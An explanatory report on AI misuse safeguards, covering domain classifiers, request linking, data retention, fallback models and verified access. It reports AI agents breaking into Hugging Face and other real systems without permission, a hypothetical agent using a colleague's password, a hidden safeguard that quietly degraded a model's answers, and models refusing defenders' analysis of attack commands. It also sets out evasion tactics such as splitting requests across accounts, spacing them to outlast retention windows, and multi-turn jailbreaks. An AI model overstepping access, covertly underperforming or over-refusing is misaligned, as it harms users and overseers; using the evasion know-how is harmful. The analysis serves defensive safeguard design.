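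Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaches, but Anthropic judged one to be a permitted repair. The other ten involved requests that were each defensive or educational when read individually. In four of these, the testers got a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

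Anthropic expects the weaker model could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, but doesn't report testing this. If that expectation is wrong, even a classifier that judged each of those requests correctly would have let through material that made an exploit easier to build.

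## What do domain classifiers miss?

A domain classifier can apply its rules correctly and still let dangerous work through. Some requests fall between two domains and contain too little from either to trigger its classifier. Some attackers split a harmful project into many requests that each look harmless. Other harms fall outside every domain the developer has listed.

### Requests between two domains

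Some of the biology that most worries developers now looks like programming. In one test of whether Mythos 5 could help create new biological weapons, Anthropic had the model analyse and design RNA sequences and compared its results with those of 57 people who work in machine learning for biology. Someone doing similar work with a coding assistant would send it mostly code, data files and error messages, which a biology classifier could mistake for ordinary programming.

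Domain classifiers can miss a request that falls partly in two domains. For example, a user might ask for a program that predicts which DNA orders a supplier's screening software would approve. A biology classifier might score this request 0.6, because it involves DNA but names no pathogen. A cyber classifier might also score it 0.6, because the user seems to want to get past a security check but not to break into a computer. If each classifier flags only requests that score at least 0.8, neither will flag this one.

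The developer could pool the scores. If b is the biology score and c is the cyber score, and we treat them as independent probabilities, the chance that the request is dangerous in at least one of the two ways is:

pooled score = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − c) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

The pooled score is above 0.8, so the system would now block the request. It would also block every harmless request with the same two scores, and there may be many of those, because computational biologists often write code about DNA. Suppose a developer handles 10 million exchanges a day, and each classifier alone wrongly blocks a different 5,000 of them. If another 10,000 harmless exchanges score about 0.6 on both classifiers, pooling doubles the number of wrongly blocked exchanges from 10,000 to 20,000.

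Pooling gets worse as the developer adds domains. With ten classifiers, an exchange that scores only 0.15 on each has a pooled score of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 0.80, so the system blocks it. The independence assumption also fails when several classifiers react to the same alarming word, because the formula counts one piece of evidence several times. Averaging the two original scores, as Anthropic does within its CBRN system, wouldn't help either, because the average is still 0.6.

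The pooled score would be better used to choose which exchanges a stronger judge should read, with both policies in front of it. Reviewing the 10,000 harmless exchanges would then take extra compute but wouldn't interrupt anyone. They make up 0.1% of the traffic, far less than the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe already escalates. The judge would still need to know enough biology to recognise the danger in the code. There seems to be no published test of deployed classifiers on requests of this kind, so the size of the gap is hard to estimate.

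### Harm spread over many requests

If an attacker and a system administrator ask the same question about scanning a network, a classifier that reads only that conversation must give them the same score. It can at least use everything in that conversation. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *BioShield*, describe a prototype filter for biology that does this. In their example, a user asks how to turn smallpox into a weapon and the model refuses. The user then asks about famous figures in the study of infectious disease, and about how their work relates to the spread of disease through the air, and eventually gets an answer to something close to the original question. BioShield gives each new prompt a risk score:

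R = αS + βH + λI

S is the harmfulness of the current prompt on a scale from 1 to 5, H is the total harmfulness of recent prompts, and I is 1 if a language model judges the user's intent to be unsafe and 0 otherwise. The weights α, β and λ set how much each part counts. With invented weights of 1, 0.5 and 2, a borderline question with S = 3 scores 3 at the start of a conversation. After three prompts that scored 5, 1 and 2, and with unsafe intent, the same question scores 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. A threshold of 6 would allow the question at the start of the conversation but stop it after those prompts. When BioShield stops a prompt, it tries to rewrite it more safely before refusing.

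In preliminary experiments, attacks that developed over several turns still succeeded 22.7% of the time against this filter. A user can also reset H to zero by opening a new conversation.

To go further, the developer has to link conversations. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and each request the attacker sends is 1.5 times as common among attackers as among other users. If the requests are independent evidence, then after n of them have been linked to one user, the odds that this user is an attacker are about 1.5ⁿ to 100,000.

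| Linked requests | Chance that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 3% |
| 30 | 66% |
| 40 | 99% |

None of these requests is worth blocking on its own, but forty of them together are strong evidence. If an attacker splits the forty among four accounts that the developer can't connect, the figure for each account returns to 0.06%.

In practice, evidence would build up more slowly because one person's requests tend to resemble each other. It would also build up against professional network testers, who send many of the same requests.

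### Thirty days of stored conversations

Anthropic used to discard some business customers' prompts and answers once its safeguards had screened them, under an arrangement called zero data retention. It ended this arrangement for its most capable models when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

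Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives several examples of attacks that are visible only across multiple requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. State-sponsored espionage and data extortion also involve long series of requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which somebody targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

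Stolen access keys are perhaps the clearest example of what domain classifiers miss. A thief who uses a company's key to send requests to Claude looks like that company, and each request may be ordinary. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the developer can detect this only by watching for abnormal behaviour over time.

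The same article notes that Anthropic argues for storing data for a meaningful period but does not argue that 30 days is the right length. A patient attacker could send the forty requests in the example above one every two days. Any 30-day period would then contain only 15 of them, and the chance of an attack, judged from those 15 alone, is about 0.4%.

Retention also has a commercial cost. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had acknowledged the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Many regulated companies accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models, because storing data with another supplier meant notifying their own customers and changing contracts. Some companies also have rules about who may read legal or medical material.

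### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it announced in September 2026 and opened as a public beta on 23 November. The customer stores the 30 days of prompts and answers in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys. Software then scans a rolling window of this traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists what the software looks for, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials.

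When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a record called a Safety Case for the customer's security team. The record contains no prompts or answers. Metz reports that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see the underlying data.

Compared with ordinary 30-day retention, EFS mainly adds privacy. It also improves detection for banks, law firms and similar customers, because their requests can be checked together instead of one at a time. In September, Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. Until then, those customers' requests could not be checked together, which is the gap the retention policy was supposed to close.

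EFS seems best suited to cases where the customer is the victim, such as when its key is stolen, because its security team has good reason to act on the alert. It offers less protection against a customer planning an attack, because the alert goes to the attacker and Anthropic can't read the conversations to check. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting EFS to eligible organisations. If the software scans each customer's data separately, an attacker who splits their activity evenly across keys from ten companies would also leave only a tenth of it in each company's data.

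EFS coverage is also incomplete. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own platform, EFS applies to requests sent through the main programming interface but doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of agents hosted by Anthropic. Hosted agents work over many steps, so they are a likely place for harm that no single request reveals.

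OpenAI is testing a counterpart called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes it as a way to identify misuse across related interactions while keeping zero data retention and sending OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. Anthropic's September announcement gives no detection or false-positive rate for EFS, so for now the case for checking requests together rests on the reasoning that related requests can reveal more together than separately, and on the attacks Anthropic says it has found.

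### Distillation and model development

Linking requests doesn't help with a harm that the system isn't designed to detect. Developers can add domains, and Anthropic added two with Fable 5, alongside its classifiers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

Domain classifiers can miss distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on an existing model's answers to copy its abilities. A distillation request may be an ordinary maths problem with a harmless answer. The damage comes from collecting answers in bulk, so a list of dangerous subjects doesn't help detect it, and a classifier that reads one exchange has little evidence to use.

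The other restriction covers the development of frontier models, including help with pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic says it doesn't want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. The restriction also protects Anthropic from competitors, which makes its motives harder to judge from outside.

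At launch, the model-development safeguard was hidden. The original system card warned that the intervention "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The system would make Fable 5 less effective instead of switching to another model. It would do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

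AI researchers were furious. Some worried that they could no longer trust tests of the model, since it might be performing badly on purpose. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic changed course late on the day after the launch and would now openly move users who trigger the safeguard to Claude Opus 4.8.

Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for attackers to search for a way round it, because they can't tell when a classifier has fired. But it also hides false positives. A researcher who got a poor answer about distributed training would probably blame the model, and Anthropic would receive no complaint that it could use to correct the classifier. Visible fallbacks in biology were annoying in June, but users could easily report the classifier's mistakes.

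Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* raises the wider objection that a developer can train a model to behave well and then alter its behaviour when somebody uses it. The public therefore also needs guarantees about what happens during use.

Anthropic could change the hidden safeguard within two days because it only had to change what happened after the system identified a request. It took longer to decide that model development should be a domain. The company traces its concern about model development to a risk report it published in February, four months before it deployed the safeguard.

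### Persuasion and other unlisted harms

Some harms, such as persuasion, may never fit into a domain. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. As described earlier, OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework for catastrophic risks, so the framework gives the company no reason to build a persuasion classifier.

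Rules for such a classifier would also be difficult to write. A charity and a fraudster could ask for the same appeal to the same donors, and nobody could tell from the text which of them would keep the money. A political message that might be harmless from one person could do harm if somebody sends a million versions of it from fake accounts. To distinguish these cases, the developer would need information about the user or the scale of the campaign.

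Other measures also protect against these harms. Anthropic tests its models on malicious influence campaigns, and refusal training may stop some of them. Protection against other harms depends on even simpler measures. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and dealt with this largely by changing the standing instructions that Claude receives on Anthropic's website and apps. An outside company that builds a product on the model writes its own instructions, so it wouldn't automatically get that fix.

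### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Weeks later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission, and UK AISI reported another from its own tests. Cyber classifiers were not running during these incidents, so the incidents don't show that the classifiers failed.

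| Incident | Models | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model | Production cyber classifiers; monitoring for agents leaving the test environment | Network security monitoring |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Classifiers and misuse monitoring | The models' own safety training |
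| UK AISI's test | Mythos 5 | Cyber safeguards | Not specified |

The companies turned these safeguards off on purpose to measure what the models could do at their most capable. In its technical report, OpenAI says only that it disabled "certain safeguards". The more specific account in the table comes from *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic describes its own incidents more clearly and notes that the models still had their safety training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 also ran without cyber safeguards in the AISI test.

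Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, before the Hugging Face attack. Staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation could continue. A better classifier wouldn't have helped if staff had treated its alerts the same way.

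OpenAI's production classifiers might well have prevented the attack, but only by blocking the test. The evaluation asked the models to carry out cyberattacks, and a cyber classifier should flag those attacks whether or not the agents stay inside their test environment. We therefore can't tell from the incidents whether a classifier would distinguish an attack OpenAI had authorised from one it hadn't.

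Developers defined the biology and cybersecurity categories by what a user might ask for, but in these incidents nobody asked the models to attack Hugging Face or the other real systems. OpenAI wrote of agents taking "dangerous actions that no human directed", and CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that the company considered the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

The same problem could arise in ordinary work. Suppose an employee asks an agent why a nightly report is slow. The agent finds a colleague's password in a file and uses it to open the payroll database. The request was harmless, and programs log in to databases all the time. A cyber classifier that looks for exploit code would find none. The action is wrong because the agent had no permission, and the exchange may not mention permission.

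Agent behaviour could become a domain of its own. Specialisation helped more there than on any other subject in the tests by Mo and colleagues, and Anthropic has begun to extend its monitoring to it. According to Help Net Security, EFS can flag agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.

The Hugging Face incident also produced false positives. Forrester, a research company, reports that commercial frontier models refused to analyse the attackers' commands for the defenders. Either classifiers or refusal training could have caused this. Either way, the system reacted to dangerous content without information about who had written it or why the user wanted it explained.

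### The case for a general layer

Since developers can't list every harm in advance, many people would add a general-purpose safeguard beneath the domain classifiers. It could catch a dangerous request that involves both biology and programming without combining scores from two classifiers, and it would give some protection against new harms before anybody had built classifiers for them.

Policy-reading classifiers make this more practical. A conventional classifier for model development would need its own constitution and training data. With gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral, the developer could write a one-page policy that forbids help with pretraining pipelines but allows coursework and academic evaluation, and start testing it the same day. Anthropic took less than three weeks to deploy its new cyber classifier in June, which is quick for a trained classifier but slower than editing a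 policy.

A developer with 30 days of stored conversations could also test a draft policy on past traffic before using it to block anyone. If the draft flagged 50,000 exchanges a day and nearly all of those in a sample were students' homework, the developer could rewrite the exceptions and test the policy again.

Both of these models did badly on LatchBio's concealed biological threats despite having a biology policy. They are therefore more promising for harms that an educated reader would recognise once somebody pointed them out. Such a reader would recognise the harm in a request to write threatening letters to election officials, but not in a disguised pathogen genome.

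A general layer would also have to block sparingly. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of 10 million daily exchanges, it would stop 10,000 harmless ones a day, in addition to those the domain classifiers stop. The developer could instead record the flags and look for groups of similar conversations, which might reveal a new kind of misuse. Anthropic's Clio tool already groups conversations and reports totals without exposing individuals. Anthropic used it in the Fable 5 system card to study the emotional tone of conversations, and a developer could study harm in a similar way. To protect privacy, Clio doesn't report groups below a minimum size, so a tool like this would be better at finding a widespread scam than a plot by three people.

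The main objection to a general layer is that it may share its builders' blind spots. In the BELLS tests, prompted judges told only to flag harm missed most of the harmful requests for expert advice. A judge with the same instructions would probably have approved questions about distributed training, since few people outside Anthropic would have called them dangerous. It would also have approved the maths problems in a distillation campaign, correctly, because each answer is harmless.

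The general layer has an advantage when the harm is visible in the text but no one has listed it. Its breadth doesn't help with the agent with the borrowed password, because a judge would need to know which systems the employee had allowed the agent to enter. A developer that kept a list of those systems could check each login against it and stop the agent without making a general judgement about harm.

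## Can fallback models and verified access make up for an imperfect classifier?

Better training can't help a classifier distinguish between two people who send the same request for opposite purposes. A developer can instead pass flagged requests to a weaker model, so that false positives do less harm, or ask users to prove who they are.

### How fallback changes the threshold

Anthropic called fallback on Fable 5 "a far better experience than an outright refusal", and users see a notice when it happens. In the earlier rule for blocking biology requests, p > B / (B + H), fallback lowers B, the loss from blocking a harmless request.

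That rule assumed that a blocked attacker gets no help, but a fallback model may give some. If h is the harm when the fallback model answers a dangerous request, the expected costs are:

cost of flagging = (1 − p) × B + p × h

cost of not flagging = p × H

As long as H is larger than h, flagging costs less when:

p > B / (B + H − h)

These invented figures set H at 1,000:

| What happens to a flagged request | B | h | Flag if the chance of danger is above |
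|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,001 |
| Answer from a weak model | 0.2 | 0 | 1 in 5,001 |
| Answer from a stronger model | 0.1 | 500 | 1 in 5,001 |
| Answer from a model nearly as capable as the main one | 0.05 | 990 | 1 in 201 |

A developer can tolerate more false positives if a weak, safe model answers flagged requests than if the system refuses them. The developer can therefore flag more requests and miss fewer attacks, even if the classifier is no better at telling requests apart. For example, if a request has a 1 in 3,000 chance of being dangerous, the developer should answer it normally when the alternative is a refusal, but should flag it when the weak model can answer instead.

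According to ClaudeKit, a third-party site about Claude, software that calls Fable 5 through Anthropic's API receives a refusal for a blocked request unless its developer has switched fallback on. For customers without fallback, B is still 1, so a threshold chosen with fallback in mind is too strict.

### When the fallback model becomes dangerous too

In the table, the stronger fallback model has the same threshold as the weak one, but it still gives an attacker whose request is flagged half the harmful help. Fallback protects people only if the fallback model is much less dangerous in the domain than the main model.

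Relying on a fallback model gets harder as the weaker models improve. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in June 2026, and by August its biology requests went to Opus 5. Anthropic justified this by noting that Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 can, but that comparison doesn't show whether Opus 5 is safe.

Anthropic was more cautious with cybersecurity than with biology. In its September benchmark tests of Fable 5.1, it sent biology tasks that triggered the safeguards to Opus 5, but sent most flagged cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. One likely reason is that Opus 5 wrote complete Firefox exploits about six times as often as Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also has its own cyber classifiers, and SecurityWeek reports that requests they flag fall back to Opus 4.8.

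By November, Opus 5.5 without safeguards outperformed Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users could access, according to Anthropic's figures. Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% against 61.7% on a test of cyberattack scenarios, and 82.6% against 79.1% on designing proteins that bind to a target. Using Opus 5.5 as a fallback without classifiers would therefore give the public roughly the abilities that Anthropic had restricted in September.

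A developer could keep an old model as the fallback, but B would grow as the capability gap between it and the main model widened. The developer could also put classifiers on a newer fallback model, but they would have to classify the same ambiguous requests as the main model's classifiers.

### Not knowing which model answered

Fallback also makes results harder to reproduce. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback for each request.

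Suppose a scientist asks Fable 5.1 to grade 1,000 research abstracts, and the classifier sends 100 of them, mostly about virology, to Opus 5. If the virology abstracts get lower grades, the scientist can't tell whether they are worse or Opus 5 grades more harshly. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the classifier would keep sending the same kind of abstract to Opus 5. Repeating the study after Anthropic updates the classifier could also give different results, even if both models stayed the same.

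Benchmark scores have a similar problem. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 led an index of model capability by four points, but the score is for Fable 5 combined with Opus 4.8. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. The five-point gap is a rough measure of how much the stricter safeguards lower the score.

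Anthropic notifies users when it switches models, which addresses the simplest form of the complaint. This doesn't help a researcher who needs one model to answer every question.

### The copyable-context theorem

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that no classifier can tell a professional from an attacker when their requests are identical. An attacker can copy a professional's question, claim the same job and answer any follow-up questions in the same way. An attacker who does this successfully gets any useful help the professional would get.

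The paper's main example is an analysis of a software flaw. The model can give several kinds of answer, and each has a value to an authorised tester, u_B, and a value to an attacker, u_M. The values here are invented:

| Answer | Value to the tester (u_B) | Value to the attacker (u_M) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Advice on protection only | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Explanation of the flaw's cause | 0.6 | 0.2 |
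| Complete exploit | 1 | 0.9 |

Suppose the developer wants testers to get an average value of at least q. It can choose any mix of answers, where μ(a) is the share of requests that receive answer a. The least help that attackers can get is:

Γ(q) = minimum of Σₐ μ(a) × u_M(a), subject to Σₐ μ(a) × u_B(a) ≥ q

For q = 0.8, the best mix answers half of the requests with an explanation and the other half with a complete exploit. Testers get 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, and attackers get 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. Answering 80% of requests with the exploit and refusing the rest would be just as useful to testers, but attackers would get 0.72.

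By the theorem, if attackers can copy everything the safeguard observes, the lowest limit any safeguard can guarantee on the help attackers get is exactly Γ(q). Attackers who copy testers perfectly receive the same mix of answers as testers. That mix must be worth at least q to testers, so it is worth at least Γ(q) to attackers. The developer can reach this minimum by ignoring the conversation and choosing answers at random from the best mix, so asking more questions can't lower it.

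The result applies to both domain classifiers and general-purpose safeguards, because the proof allows the safeguard unlimited computing power. It therefore goes further than the theorem by Ball and colleagues, which concerned filters that run much faster than the model. The result also holds with fallback. An answer from a weaker model adds another row to the table, which can lower Γ(q) if the answer is useful to testers and of little use to attackers.

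The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **Every useful answer also helps some attacker.** This makes Γ(q) greater than zero, but it could still be very small. The assumption fits exploit development better than it fits a question about what a protein is.
- **Attackers can imitate legitimate users perfectly.** If the closest imitation still differs from real users by δ, on a scale from 0 to 1, the guaranteed minimum could fall as low as Γ(q) − δ. With δ at 0.2, that would be 0.35 in the example.
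- **The developer insists on helping legitimate users with the task.** Very few people have a good reason to ask for a nerve agent recipe, so a developer can set q to zero and refuse everyone.

As evidence that attackers imitate professionals, the paper cites a cyber espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which the attackers split their work into smaller tasks and falsely claimed to represent a legitimate security organisation. An amateur might imitate an expert less convincingly, so classifiers can still be useful against the novices that many biology safeguards were built to stop.

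### What a credential adds

A developer can do better than Γ(q) if it has evidence about users that attackers can't copy. Suppose 80% of legitimate testers can pass an identity check but only 1% of attackers can. If the developer gives complete exploits to verified users and refuses everyone else, testers still get an average value of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, but the average value to attackers falls from 0.55 to 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009.

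Verification also lowers the estimated risk of a single request. If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, learning that the sender passed this check reduces that chance to about 1 in 80,000. In the earlier table, that is low enough for the main model to answer.

A check that many attackers can pass is much less useful. The paper shows that a credential can lower the minimum by at most d. For a yes-or-no check, d is the difference between the share of legitimate users who pass and the share of attackers who pass. If 60% of testers and 40% of attackers pass, d is 0.2 and attackers still get at least 0.35.

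To guarantee that attackers get no help, the developer needs a credential that no attacker can obtain. Even then, verified access helps only the legitimate users who hold one.

### How the access programmes compare

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, which the company introduced in October:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real |
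| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |

Individuals may have to show photo ID and take a live selfie, while organisations give their business registration details. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough, and both are easy to fake. It works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access.

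The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved scientists looser biology safeguards on Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. It was invitation-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs, but had opened to applications by November.

OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Trusted Access for Cyber. The Machine Herald (2026) reports that OpenAI announced it in February, with three levels of access based on identity and trust. In April, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to the security site AppSec Santa (2026).

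| | Cyber Verification Program | Life Sciences Verification Program | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Security professionals, including some individuals | Vetted life scientists | Verified defenders |
| What it unlocks | Defensive work, with offensive work in the higher tiers | Professional biology research | OpenAI's strongest cyber capabilities |
| What remains in place | Bans on acts such as extortion, some classifier blocks, data retention by default | Safeguards outside the life sciences, 30-day retention on Mythos by default | Content safeguards and misuse controls |

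OpenAI's separate route for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and asks participants to confirm that they have a named person responsible for insider threats. An individual biologist wouldn't qualify, although Anthropic's cyber programme accepts applications from individual security researchers.

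### Who gets left out

Verification excludes some legitimate users, such as the 20% of testers in the example above who can't pass the check. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's cyber programme to banks' identity checks, and points out that researchers can no longer do offensive security research from an anonymous account.

Independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access even if they give their names. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) adds that an organisation's legal environment or a mainly military, intelligence or police customer base may count against it. Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations when it launched.

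Scientists also had to wait to use Anthropic's most capable model for life-science research. When *Claude accelerates protein design* reported results the company had obtained partly with Mythos models, that model still blocked such tasks for other users.

Anthropic replies that most people don't need verification for cybersecurity work. Anyone can use its general models to review code and repair known flaws, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days. Approval can also be quick. In an account published by AppSec Santa, a researcher says Claude blocked them in the morning and Anthropic approved them the same afternoon.

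That works well for ordinary programmers and many defenders. It doesn't help an independent researcher who writes exploits for a living, whose work may be no more dangerous than a large firm's. Anthropic could help such researchers qualify for its higher tiers by accepting evidence that individuals can provide, such as a public record of responsibly reported flaws.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest users

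Verified accounts are valuable to thieves because they come with looser safeguards. In the earlier example, if theft raised the share of attackers with a credential from 1% to 10%, the help attackers received would rise tenfold, from 0.009 to 0.09. That is still much less than the 0.55 they would get without verification.

For Defense Access, Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication and access keys that expire within seven days. A key stolen at a random point in that period would work for three and a half days on average. Anthropic planned to stop allowing these keys and to require phishing-resistant authentication from 15 December 2026. The higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

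Tech Jacks Solutions notes that a larger programme is harder to audit and that verifying thousands of users is harder than verifying forty. If each account independently had a 0.1% chance of being in the wrong hands, the chance of at least one such account would be 4% among 40 users and 99% among 5,000. Limiting the most dangerous capabilities to 25 users per organisation reduces this risk, but the risk still depends on how many organisations Anthropic approves.

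Verified access can't stop an approved tester from attacking a system without permission. In-house and government teams applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, but a dishonest employee could ignore this rule. Anthropic therefore keeps monitoring approved users and by default requires that people can review the conversations its software flags. The reviewers may still need to ask the system's owner whether a test was authorised.
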